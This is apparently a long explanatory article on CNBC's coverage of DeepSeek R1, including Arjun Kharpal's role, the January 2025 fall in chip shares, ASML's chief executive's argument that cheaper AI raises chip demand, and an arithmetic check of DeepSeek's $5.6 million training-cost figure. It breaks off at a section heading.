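# Arjun Kharpal and CNBC's coverage of DeepSeek R1 and the January 2025 market shock

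## What did DeepSeek release, and which parts of CNBC's coverage were Kharpal's?

DeepSeek-R1 is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released as a free download on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek's published scores put it level with o1, then OpenAI's leading model for hard math and programming problems. A month earlier, DeepSeek had said that it trained V3, the model R1 is built on, for about $5.6 million, far less than American rivals were spending. On Monday 27 January, investors sold shares across the AI industry. Nvidia, the American designer of most of the chips that AI developers use, lost $589 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then, according to the Reuters Institute's *What DeepSeek may mean for the future of journalism and generative AI*.

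The business news network CNBC covered the episode extensively, crediting at least ten journalists, including Arjun Kharpal. CNBC Africa's *Fears around uncontrollable AI are growing* (2025) introduced Kharpal that February as the network's senior technology correspondent. The job was in London, according to the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Arjun Kharpal*, but Kharpal had earlier worked from Guangzhou, in southern China, after moving there in 2018 to open a CNBC bureau. Blockworks' *Arjun Kharpal* gives the beat as Asia, Big Tech, semiconductors, AI and cryptocurrency. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose main difficulty was getting American chips, plainly fell within that beat. Paris Blockchain Week's *Arjun Kharpal* adds regular television work, on programmes such as *Squawk Box Europe*, and co-hosting the podcast *Beyond the Valley*. These biographies share whole sentences,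 so they probably come from one text that CNBC or Kharpal supplied, which makes them decent evidence for posts and dates.

### The company and its two models

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund, which trades using mathematical models. Gordon (2025) traced the history for Fortune in *How a Chinese AI startup with a 'joke of a budget'*. Liang Wenfeng studied AI at Zhejiang University and then co-founded the fund, which managed 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) by 2019. In 2023 the fund set up DeepSeek in Hangzhou as a separate company. High-Flyer still owned all of it in January 2025, according to analysts at the investment bank Jefferies cited in a CNBC article that survives as NBC New York's *DeepSeek's hardware spend could be as high as $500 million*. The public therefore could not buy shares in DeepSeek, and investors who wanted to act on its success had to trade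 in other companies.

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 first, in late December 2024. It is a general-purpose large language model, like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and it starts answering as soon as it receives a question. It has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In *DeepSeek's AI claims have shaken the world*, Browne and Butts described V3 as much smaller than many rivals and cited expert estimates of at least a trillion parameters for OpenAI's latest model, though OpenAI publishes no figure. V3 uses a "mixture of experts" design, in which different parts of the network handle different inputs, so it uses only a fraction of its parameters for any one piece of text.

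R1 is a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on top of V3. Matt Sheehan, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (2025), described such models as working through a long chain of logic before answering, an approach that OpenAI had pioneered the year before. Given a competition math problem, R1 first writes out its working, which may include a failed attempt and a fresh start, and then gives a result. This tends to help on problems with many steps, but it makes each answer more expensive to produce because the model has to generate the text of the working too. R1 shows that working to the user, which Gordon noted as a difference from o1.

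Mok wrote in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* that V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and R1 about as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek itself reported that R1's results were "comparable" to o1's on six benchmarks, including AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), Codeforces (programming contests) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

CNBC's wording was looser. Browne and Butts opened with a claim that the new model "outperforms OpenAI's" and reported the more modest "comparable" further down. Harring, in *DeepSeek*, wrote that R1 reportedly beat OpenAI's latest model in many third-party tests. Some of the reporting also conflated V3 and R1. The $5.6 million figure was for V3, but most of the excitement was about R1, so a reader could easily think that DeepSeek had built R1 from scratch for that sum.

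Browne and Butts took the prices that customers pay for R1 itself and for OpenAI's o1 from the two companies' websites. DeepSeek charged 55 cents per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and $2.19 per million tokens of output. OpenAI charged $15 and $60, roughly 27 times as much for each. A low price does not prove a low training cost, since a company can sell below cost to win customers, and Gordon described a price war in China during 2024 in which some firms cut their prices by as much as 90%.

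CNBC's reporters called both models "open-source", but "open-weight" is more exact, because DeepSeek published the trained parameters and anyone may download and run them. DeepSeek's own app follows Chinese censorship rules on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Gordon's colleague David Meyer found that a downloaded copy running on a user's own hardware will answer some of the same questions, though inconsistently.

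### Why the chips mattered

Training a language model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters as it processes text. Graphics processing units (GPUs) suit this work because they perform thousands of small calculations at once. A model of V3's size does not fit on one GPU, so developers split the job among hundreds or thousands of them, and the chips have to keep exchanging results. Training speed depends on how fast each chip calculates and how fast the chips exchange data.

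The US export rules of October 2022 barred sales to China of chips that combined high computing power with very fast links to other chips, which ruled out Nvidia's A100 and its newer, stronger H100. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links that it could legally sell in China. In October 2023 the US tightened the rules to cover powerful chips even if they had slower links, which ended legal sales of the H800 to China.

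DeepSeek said that it trained V3 on just under 2,050 H800s. Quartz compared this with the tens of thousands of more advanced chips that American firms were using for models of similar size. RUSI's *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* dates the purchase of the H800s to before October 2023. High-Flyer disclosed in mid-2022, months before the first rules, that it had also bought 10,000 A100s. On this account DeepSeek broke no American rule, because sales of each type of chip were still legal at the time. But Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC in the week before the crash that DeepSeek also possessed banned chips. DeepSeek denied this.

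### From V3 to the Paris summit

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) lists DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which includes the cost figure, with the date 27 December 2024. Investors therefore had the figure for a month before they acted on it. CNBC had begun investigating DeepSeek before R1 was released. As part of that investigation, the network recorded a long interview on 7 January with Chetan Puttagunta, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, about the AI race between the United States and China. The interview is available in GoTranscript's *AI Race*.

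CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* points out that DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. Liang met the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, the same day. On 21 January OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on computing infrastructure in the United States. It was the largest spending promise in the industry's history, and R1 became the best-known argument against such spending. The research paper on R1 came out on 22 January.

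CNBC published its first big piece on DeepSeek on Friday 24 January, a 40-minute video by Deirdre Bosa that CNBC Africa carried as *How China's New AI Model DeepSeek Is Threatening U.S. Dominance* (2025). By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. Share prices fell that Monday, and DeepSeek released an image generator, Janus Pro, the same day.

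On Wednesday, 29 January, OpenAI told CNBC that it was reviewing reports that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, a practice known as distillation. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing advanced chips, published its quarterly results that day, and Kharpal interviewed its chief executive. On Thursday, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called R1 "clearly a great model" at an event in Washington.

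The next developments came in Paris, where France was about to host a summit of political leaders and technology executives. On Sunday 9 February, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave his opinion of DeepSeek at a Google event in the city, and President Emmanuel Macron announced 109 billion euros of private investment in French AI. The summit opened on Monday. On Tuesday 11 February, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a drive to raise 200 billion euros for AI in Europe and told delegates that "global leadership is still up for grabs", as Fortune (2025) reported.

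### Who reported what

Many of CNBC's articles from these weeks survive as copies on other sites. The Australian site The Nightly kept the main authors' names, but NBC's local stations in Los Angeles, New York and Miami ran the articles without bylines, and the aggregator Newsio usually did too. The table credits an item to CNBC alone if no copy names its author.

| Date (2025) | Item | Reporter | Subject |
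|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January | Video | Deirdre Bosa | DeepSeek and the American lead in AI |
| 27 January | Video interview, recorded 7 January | Deirdre Bosa | Chetan Puttagunta on the US and China |
| 27 January | Article | Alex Harring, with Lee Ying Shan and Michael Bloom | The sell-off in the US |
| 27 January | Article | Reid (surname only) | The global sell-off |
| 29 January | Interview, with an unsigned article | Arjun Kharpal (interview); CNBC (article) | ASML's chief executive on demand for chips |
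| 30 January | Article | Ryan Browne and Dylan Butts, with Katrina Bishop and Hayden Field | Doubts about DeepSeek's claims |
| 30 or 31 January | Article | CNBC | An outside estimate of DeepSeek's hardware spending |
| 31 January | Video | CNBC International | Whether DeepSeek changes the AI race |
| 4 February | Article | CNBC | DeepSeek and open-source AI |
| 4 February | Podcast | Arjun Kharpal | Loss of control over advanced AI |
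| 9 February | Article | CNBC | Demis Hassabis on DeepSeek |
| 10 February | Article | CNBC, with a contribution from Arjun Kharpal | French AI investment, with a passage on DeepSeek |

Kharpal's clearest credit is for the ASML interview. The copy of the article at NBC Los Angeles attributes the answers of ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, to "an interview with CNBC's Arjun Kharpal". Fouquet told Kharpal that cheaper AI would mean more demand for chips. Kharpal may also have written the article, but the copy doesn't show whether he did.

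The case for crediting Kharpal with the French investment report is weaker. He spoke on 10 February to Victor Riparbelli, who runs the British AI company Synthesia. *France unveils 109-billion-euro AI investment as Europe looks to keep up* (2025), a copy of the report at Newsio, attributes Riparbelli's quotations, which are about European infrastructure, to that conversation. A fuller copy, also at Newsio (2025), ends with a line that lists Kharpal as a contributor but doesn't name the main author. The article also has several paragraphs on DeepSeek's costs and on fears of an investment bubble, but there is no good reason to attribute those to Kharpal in particular.

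The podcast *Fears around uncontrollable AI are growing* (2025) came out in the middle of the DeepSeek coverage but is hardly part of it. Kharpal recorded it in Davos in January with Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, and CNBC released it on 4 February. The published chapter list runs from the definition of artificial general intelligence to American and European regulation, with no chapter on DeepSeek.

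The authorship of CNBC's report on Hassabis is disputed, and neither Newsio's copy nor NBC Miami's, *DeepSeek's AI model is 'the best work' out of China*, has a byline. The report ends by mentioning that Tegmark and Bengio "recently shared their concerns with CNBC", which must refer to Kharpal's podcast or to CNBC's write-up of it, copied by Newsio as *'Dangerous proposition': Top scientists warn of out-of-control AI* (2025). Kharpal was also interviewing people about the French announcement the next day. Both facts are consistent with Kharpal being the author, but they fit equally well with a colleague linking to the network's recent work, as online reporters often do. Until a signed copy turns up, the report should be attributed only to CNBC. In Newsio's copy, Hassabis calls Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash models more efficient than "DeepMind's model", a slip for DeepSeek's, while NBC Miami's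 copy corrects the sentence and notes the change.

The article on hardware spending also names no reporter, nor does the one on open-source models, which Newsio (2025) reproduced. The same is true of the 31 January video, which CNBC Africa listed as *DeepSeek* (2025).

This record is probably missing a good deal. Even signed articles can lose credits when they are republished. The Nightly's copy of the Browne and Butts article omits the two contributors whom Newsio kept. Kharpal also appeared regularly on air, and live television leaves even less of a record. The surviving record from December 2024 to February 2025 includes one interview prompted by DeepSeek, one contribution to an article that discusses it and one podcast on a related subject, but no DeepSeek article under Kharpal's own byline. On this evidence, Bosa did more than Kharpal to bring DeepSeek to CNBC's audience before the crash,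 and Browne and Butts did more to examine its claims afterwards.

By 2026 Kharpal was hosting CNBC's technology podcast, *The Tech Download*, according to RAISE Summit's *Arjun Kharpal*. That January, a year after the market shock, Hassabis was a guest and discussed how far Chinese models trail Western ones, as Gülen (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months*.

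## Why did chip shares fall, and what did Kharpal's ASML interview add?

Investors sold chip shares on 27 January 2025 because they feared that cheaper AI models would need fewer chips. Two days later Christophe Fouquet, the chief executive of ASML, told Kharpal that the world would need more chips because people would find more uses for cheaper AI. Chip sales have since risen sharply, so the investors' forecast was bad, but the rise doesn't prove that Fouquet's explanation was right.

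### The losses on 27 January

Although chip shares fell steeply, Choe (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *Tech stocks tank as Chinese AI competitor makes its debut* that most American stocks rose that day. The table shows changes at the close, taken from Choe, a CNBC report that survives as NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* by Taboga (2026), an economist at Italy's central bank.

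| Share or index | Change at the close | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Constellation Energy (electricity) | −20.8% | Choe |
| Broadcom (chips) | −17% | NBC DFW |
| Nvidia (chips) | −16.9% | Choe |
| Oracle (data centers) | −14% | NBC DFW |
| ASML (chipmaking machines) | −7% | Choe |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | Taboga |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | Taboga |
| Amazon | +0.2% | Taboga |
| Meta | +1.9% | Taboga |
| Nasdaq Composite | −3.1% | Choe |
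| S&P 500 | −1.5% | Choe |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | +0.7% | Choe |

Figures reported during the session differ slightly from the closing ones. Before trading ended, Harring reported for CNBC that Nvidia was down 17.3% and Broadcom more than 16%. Axios' *Nvidia shares plunge as DeepSeek promises new AI path* gave Nvidia's price as $118.03 at 3:45 pm in New York, and the stock closed at $118.58.

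Estimates of Nvidia's loss also vary. Bloomberg reported $589 billion in an article carried by Insurance Journal (2026). Reuters reported $593 billion in Business Day's *China’s DeepSeek shakes up tech sector as AI race hots up* (2025), probably because it used a slightly different number of shares, and CNBC rounded to "close to $600 billion". The previous record for a one-day loss was also Nvidia's, at $279 billion in September 2024.

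### From cheaper training to lower share prices

Nvidia's share price in January 2025 reflected investors' expectations of large profits for many years. The stock had risen 239% in 2023 and 171% in 2024. Javier Correonero, an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Tech Stocks Slide on Chinese AI Disruption*, said such prices rested on the belief that more spending produced better AI models, so the big technology companies would keep buying GPUs. On the Friday before the crash, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta expected to invest up to $65 billion that year.

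DeepSeek's claims threatened this belief. If DeepSeek could train a competitive model on a modest number of weaker chips, other developers could learn to do the same and reach their goals with fewer GPUs and smaller budgets than they had planned. Nvidia would then sell fewer chips, perhaps at lower prices, because customers would have less reason to pay extra for the best ones. Chip factories would order fewer machines from ASML, and data centers would use less electricity, which explains why power companies' shares fell too. A 17% drop in Nvidia's shares is roughly what would follow if investors cut their forecasts of its profits by a sixth for every future year.

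The losses mostly fit this reasoning. Meta and Amazon, which buy huge numbers of chips, closed slightly up while their suppliers fell sharply. Alphabet and Microsoft buy chips too but still fell, perhaps because investors also saw DeepSeek as a rival to their AI products. Tufts University's *What We’ve Learned from the DeepSeek AI Shock, a Year Later* likewise identifies the claim that R1 needed far fewer chips as the main cause of the selling.

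Several analysts disputed this reasoning that day, mostly the assumption that cheaper models would lead to smaller budgets. The investment bank Cantor wrote that investors feared "peak spending on GPUs" and advised clients to buy Nvidia. Srini Pajjuri of Raymond James, whom Harring quoted, thought DeepSeek might make the big American cloud companies more urgent about using their advantage in GPUs. The technology analyst Gene Munster thought the largest buyers wanted a faster route to more capable AI and would not change their plans for a cheaper one. On this argument, a developer that learns to get more from each chip builds a better model with the same number of chips, so demand for chips can hold up even if nobody uses AI more than before.

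### Why did the fall come so late?

When chip shares fell, DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 had been public for a month and R1 had been available for a week. Taboga explains the delay by what investors learned in the meantime from outside analyses and early figures on the app's popularity.

This seems right. DeepSeek, which few investors knew, made a surprising claim about V3's cost, and R1's results made that claim matter more. People could also try R1. The app climbed past ChatGPT during a burst of interest over the weekend, when American stock exchanges were closed, so investors had two days of news to act on when trading opened.

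*Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) also dates the peak of public attention to 27 January. But it bases that date on app rankings, press coverage and the market fall itself, so it can't establish that attention caused the selling.

Companies were also reporting their annual results, and the Stargate announcement had lifted some AI shares only days earlier. SoftBank, one of Stargate's backers, fell 8.3% in Tokyo, which Choe noted brought it closer to its price before the announcement. Some of the selling was probably hasty. Dave Sekera, a strategist at Morningstar, wrote that afternoon that people were "selling first and will ask questions later".

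### What Fouquet told Kharpal

Nvidia regained part of its loss on Tuesday, while technology shares in Europe and Japan fell for a second day. Kharpal interviewed Fouquet on Wednesday, the day ASML reported its results. ASML sells its most advanced machines, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, to chip manufacturers, which supply companies such as Nvidia, so it is several steps up the supply chain from the developers who train AI models.

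Fouquet would not discuss R1 specifically. He told Kharpal that, in general, "a lower cost of AI could mean more applications", and that more applications would mean more demand for chips over time. According to NBC Los Angeles, Fouquet said the industry had to solve two problems, cost and energy consumption, before AI could spread from the big cloud companies to ordinary phones and PCs. He therefore welcomed anything that lowered the cost.

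Fouquet also said he saw no sign of slowing demand for AI chips. The cloud companies were investing heavily in research and development and wanted to continue. There was "a lot of discussion" about DeepSeek, but no customer had asked ASML how it would affect demand.

A second CNBC article, republished by NBC DFW, includes the part of the interview about China. Chinese chipmakers had stocked up on ASML's machines ahead of American restrictions. ASML could not meet all its orders in 2022 and ended that year with a huge Chinese backlog, which it had since worked through. Fouquet expected China to account for a smaller share of sales in 2025 than in the previous two years.

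ASML's net bookings, the value of new orders, were 7.09 billion euros in the fourth quarter of 2024, far above the 3.99 billion analysts had expected and the 2.63 billion booked in the third quarter. EUV machines made up 3 billion of the fourth-quarter total. Sales and profit also beat forecasts, but by much less. ASML's shares rose as much as 11% during the morning and closed 5.6% higher. The rebound was weaker in the United States, where the Philadelphia index of chip shares edged up 0.1%, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

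These bookings provide almost no evidence about DeepSeek, because customers placed the orders between October and December, before DeepSeek released R1 and, except in the last few days, before it released V3. Ben Barringer, an analyst at Quilter Cheviot, said the results offered "reassurance to the market". That is a fair description of how investors felt, but the orders show only that chipmakers were expanding strongly before the shock.

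ASML also kept its 2025 sales forecast at 30 to 35 billion euros, but it already had about 36 billion euros of unfilled orders, more than a full year's sales at the top of that range. Even if AI companies had started cutting their budgets that week, the cuts might not have affected ASML much until later.

The remark about customers was Fouquet's only direct evidence on DeepSeek. It was weak evidence because he made it two days after the crash, and a chip manufacturer would have little reason to reconsider its orders until its own customers did. Investors were asking about DeepSeek, which dominated ASML's call with them that day, according to Hogg (2025) in *ASML boss cites ‘Moore’s law’ for DeepSeek optimism*. Fouquet also had an interest in the answer, because his company's shares had just fallen 7% on fears about demand.

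On the call, Fouquet made a better argument based on history. He cited Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more computing power for the same money, and said that falling costs had created more opportunity in the chip industry for 40 to 60 years. This makes it plausible that lower costs generally raise demand, but it doesn't show whether any particular fall in cost will do so, or how soon.

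### The Jevons paradox

Economists call the effect Fouquet described the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century British economist. He noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found many new uses for cheaper power. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, cited the paradox on the day of the crash, and former Intel chief Pat Gelsinger made a similar case, Fortune (2025) reported. Both had careers tied to selling computing. Jeremy Kahn, a journalist without that interest, reached much the same conclusion in Fortune (2025).

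Whether the paradox occurs depends on how much use grows. Suppose a company spends $1,000 a month on 100 million tokens of AI output, at $10 per million, and the price then falls to $1 per million. If the company uses five times as many tokens, it spends $500. If it uses ten times as many, it still spends $1,000, and if it uses twenty times as many, it spends $2,000.

The same arithmetic applies to chips if the price fell because each token now takes a tenth of the computing. Use must grow more than tenfold before demand for chips rises. But if the price fell only because the seller accepted a smaller profit, any growth in use requires more computing. Fouquet did not account for this threshold. More applications mean more demand than there would be without them, but total demand for chips can still fall if each application saves enough computing. He gave Kharpal no estimate of that saving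 or of the growth in applications.

The evidence on how users respond to price is mixed. *State of AI* (2026) examined 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models. It found that demand was inelastic overall, meaning that when prices fall, use grows by a smaller factor. In the example above, that would put growth below the tenfold threshold. The paper also found some sign of the Jevons paradox among very cheap, fast models, which people built into so many tasks that total consumption rose sharply.

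### Chip demand since the crash

The spending cuts that investors feared did not come. In its first results after the crash, Nvidia said demand remained strong, according to Tech Brew's *Why DeepSeek hasn’t slowed Nvidia’s roll* (2025). By January 2026, analysts expected, on average, that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet would make about $475 billion in capital investments that year, according to Insurance Journal.

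Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. It reached $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Data centers supplied $107.6 billion of that, and Nvidia forecast about $130 billion for the following quarter. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had said within a month of the crash that investors got it wrong, according to Nolan's *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff* (2025). Huang was not neutral, but the investors who feared weaker chip sales were wrong about the next two years.

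Taboga goes further and calls the growth in token use the Jevons paradox in practice. Weekly use on OpenRouter rose about 109-fold, from 0.53 trillion tokens when R1 came out to 58 trillion in July 2026. Even the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which lost market share, processed nearly 40 times as many tokens as before.

This is consistent with Fouquet's argument but doesn't prove it. Models also became much more capable over those 18 months, and developers turned to reasoning models and agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Both use far more tokens per task, as Taboga acknowledges, so companies would have wanted more chips for that work even if prices had stayed the same. OpenRouter is also only one marketplace, and some of its growth may reflect customers switching from others. We also can't tell from higher sales what Nvidia would have sold if DeepSeek had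 never published R1. Some of the largest spending plans, including Stargate and Meta's $65 billion, were public before the crash.

### Why later releases moved markets less

DeepSeek released seven more model updates in the following 11 months without causing another crash. Around the start of 2026, CNBC examined why in an article that Vietnam Star reposted without a byline. Analysts told the network that the updates improved V3 and R1 but were not entirely new models, partly because DeepSeek was short of computing power. AI spending had also held up through 2025, and new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reassured investors about the American lead.

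DeepSeek's next major model, V4, also got a muted response in April 2026. Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Reuters that share prices already allowed for new competitors, according to a report in Deccan Herald. Stock markets in South Korea and Taiwan, both home to major chipmakers, reached new highs on the following Monday.

Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, came closer to repeating the shock when it released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The S&P 500 fell 1.5%, as it had on 27 January 2025, but Nvidia lost only 4.6%, while Zhipu AI, a Chinese rival of Moonshot, lost 35.1%. Kimi K3 was a strong model, but Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, far more than DeepSeek had charged for R1. Kimi K3 also needed expensive hardware. In *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, Ji and Pedone (2026) cited an estimate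 of $4 million to $6 million for each rack of Nvidia equipment suited to running it.

The contrast suggests that chip shares fell in 2025 more because of DeepSeek's claims about cost than because of R1's quality. This evidence isn't conclusive, because investors in July 2026 were also reacting to the war with Iran and to weak results from Netflix and the chip manufacturer TSMC, as The Next Web pointed out.

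## Did DeepSeek's model really cost $5.6 million, and how did CNBC test the claim?

The $5.6 million figure is a believable estimate of the computing cost of one training run for DeepSeek-V3. It excludes V3's other development costs and the extra training that produced R1. CNBC's main attempt to check the figure was a 30 January article by Browne and Butts. They asked experts for their views and compared prices but did not work through DeepSeek's arithmetic, which had been public since December.

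### The sum behind the figure

In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek calculated the cost from GPU hours, each of which is one chip working for one hour. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million GPU hours on H800s. Extending the length of text that V3 can handle took another 119,000, and post-training, which turns the raw model into a usable assistant, took 5,000. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, so the total of 2.788 million hours came to $5.576 million.

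DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centers, according to *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The $2 rent is therefore hypothetical and stands in for the cost of owning and running the chips. Doubling it to $4 would bring the run to $11.2 million, which is still cheap for a model this good.

The costs excluded from the $5.6 million matter far more. DeepSeek wrote that the sum covers only V3's official training and leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a model to see how much it contributes. The sum also excludes salaries.

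### Were the reported hours enough?

An outsider can check this roughly. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token of text: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. Only the parameters that V3 uses for a given token count, which is 37 billion of its 671 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives:

- Calculations needed: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.29 × 10²⁴
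- Chip time: 2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 9.59 × 10⁹ seconds
- Speed required of each chip: about 343 trillion calculations per second

The H800 can reach that speed. Patel and colleagues point out that it has the same computing power as the H100. The H100's peak for ordinary training is about 990 trillion calculations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,980 trillion with less precise 8-bit numbers, based on the specifications in Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*. V3's training mixed the two formats. The required speed is 35% of the first peak and 17% of the second, and real training runs always fall well short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data. A required speed above the peak would have shown that DeepSeek's numbers were impossible.

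In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) later reported 385 trillion calculations per second for each chip, a little higher than the estimate above because they also counted the work of relating each token to earlier ones. Their 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that pace, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU hours, almost exactly what DeepSeek had reported in December.

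Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* made a similar calculation and found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported its costs. Epoch AI assumed a slower version of the H800 than Zhao and colleagues' figures imply, so it estimated that the chips ran at 23% of their 8-bit peak. Because this rate was modest, it thought the real puzzle was why the run had been so expensive.

None of these checks is fully independent, because the number of training tokens comes from DeepSeek. Outsiders can't verify that number, although they can download V3 and count its parameters. Epoch AI considered the reported 14.8 trillion tokens normal for a model of this size. The calculation shows that 2.8 million GPU hours were enough for the training DeepSeek described, but it can't prove that the company used only that many.

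### How V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time

V3's mixture-of-experts design lets it leave most of its parameters idle. Each of 58 layers has one shared expert and 256 "routed experts", which are separate blocks of parameters. For each token, the layer uses the shared expert and the eight routed experts with the highest scores. Epoch AI calculated that the routed experts hold 653 billion parameters. The model uses one in 32 of these for each token, or about 20 billion, and the roughly 18 billion parameters outside the routed experts bring the total close to 37 billion.

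Zhao and colleagues put V3's training at 250 billion calculations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. But a token's eight experts may be on different machines, and moving data between machines is slow, so DeepSeek restricted each token to experts on at most four machines and scheduled the transfers to overlap with calculation. It also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 16-bit ones.

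### What did R1 cost?

On the day of the crash, McKenna (2025) wrote in Fortune, in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, that DeepSeek claimed to have made R1 in two months for under $6 million, but that figure was for V3. Browne and Butts opened their article by referring to a "new AI model", which could lead readers to make the same mistake, though they correctly attributed the figure to V3 later.

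The $5.6 million figure appeared in DeepSeek's V3 report from December 2024. CNBC's unsigned report of 9 February, in NBC Miami's copy, traced the cost claim to a research paper released "last month", which would mean January, when DeepSeek released its R1 paper. Patel and colleagues noted at the time that the R1 paper did not mention how much computing DeepSeek had used.

DeepSeek did not give a separate cost figure for R1 until September 2025, in the supplement to a peer-reviewed article in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). A table in the supplement combines this figure with those for V3, both calculated at $2 an hour. R1-Zero was an experimental model that learned to reason through rewards for correct answers, and DeepSeek built on it to make R1.

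| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Additional total for R1** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

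The new figure caused the opposite confusion. A headline such as CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* leaves out the cost of V3, the model R1 was built on. The two totals add up to $5.87 million, so the reporters who wrote in January that R1 cost about $6 million happened to be nearly right.

Even the combined sum is incomplete, because the table leaves out DeepSeek's earlier experiments on a smaller model, which used A100s. Before DeepSeek published its figure for R1's additional training, Epoch AI had estimated that cost at around $1 million, more than three times as much. With either number, V3 accounts for most of the total.

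### Objections to the interpretation

Browne and Butts compared the $5.6 million with the billions of dollars that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had spent to train and run their models. The comparison was between the cost of one training run and years of spending on many models and on serving customers.

The best correction in CNBC's coverage came from Paul Triolo, who leads China and technology policy at the advisory firm DGA Group. He told CNBC that the $5.6 million figure was for a single training run and that DeepSeek had stressed this. He thought the full cost was probably much higher, though still below what the big American developers spent. His account matches the V3 report and does not dispute the figure itself.

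Others made the same objection more forcefully. Gavin Baker of the hedge fund Atreides Management, whom McKenna quoted, accepted that a $6 million run could produce a model of R1's quality, but only at a lab that had already spent hundreds of millions on research and had access to much larger chip clusters. In his *Written Testimony* to a House committee, Gregory Allen also called the comparison with American budgets unfair. He slightly overstated the case by saying that the figure excluded post-training, which DeepSeek did include.

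Demis Hassabis told Bloomberg that the claim was "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" because DeepSeek seemed to have reported only the cost of the final round of training (Sun and Mackenzie, *Google AI chief says DeepSeek's cost claims are 'exaggerated'*, 10 February 2025). DeepSeek had disclosed this, so the criticism applies better to the coverage than to the company. Hassabis also said that Google's Gemini was more efficient, but the article includes no figures to support that.

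Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis tried to estimate the larger cost. They believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, a family that includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20. They estimated total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them. CNBC's headline on the estimate put hardware spending "as high as $500 million", although Patel and colleagues had written that it was well above $500 million.

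Marketplace's *What you should know about the Chinese start-up DeepSeek* contrasted the $1.6 billion with the $5.6 million, but both can be true. Fifty thousand chips running for a year supply 438 million GPU hours, and V3 needed less than 1% of that. The rest could go to experiments, other models, answering users' questions and High-Flyer's trading. The $1.6 billion estimate is much less certain than the figure for V3, since it depends on SemiAnalysis's private research into who bought which chips.

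It is fairer to compare the cost of V3's training run with that of other training runs. Patel and colleagues put the cost of training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the tens of millions of dollars, and Marketplace cited a 2023 statement by OpenAI that one of its models had cost more than $100 million. V3 still looks cheap, but some of the gap was predictable. Patel and colleagues cited estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $6 million two years later. V3 was a real advance in efficiency, but on these numbers it was in line with the existing trend.

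### Objections to the number and the chips

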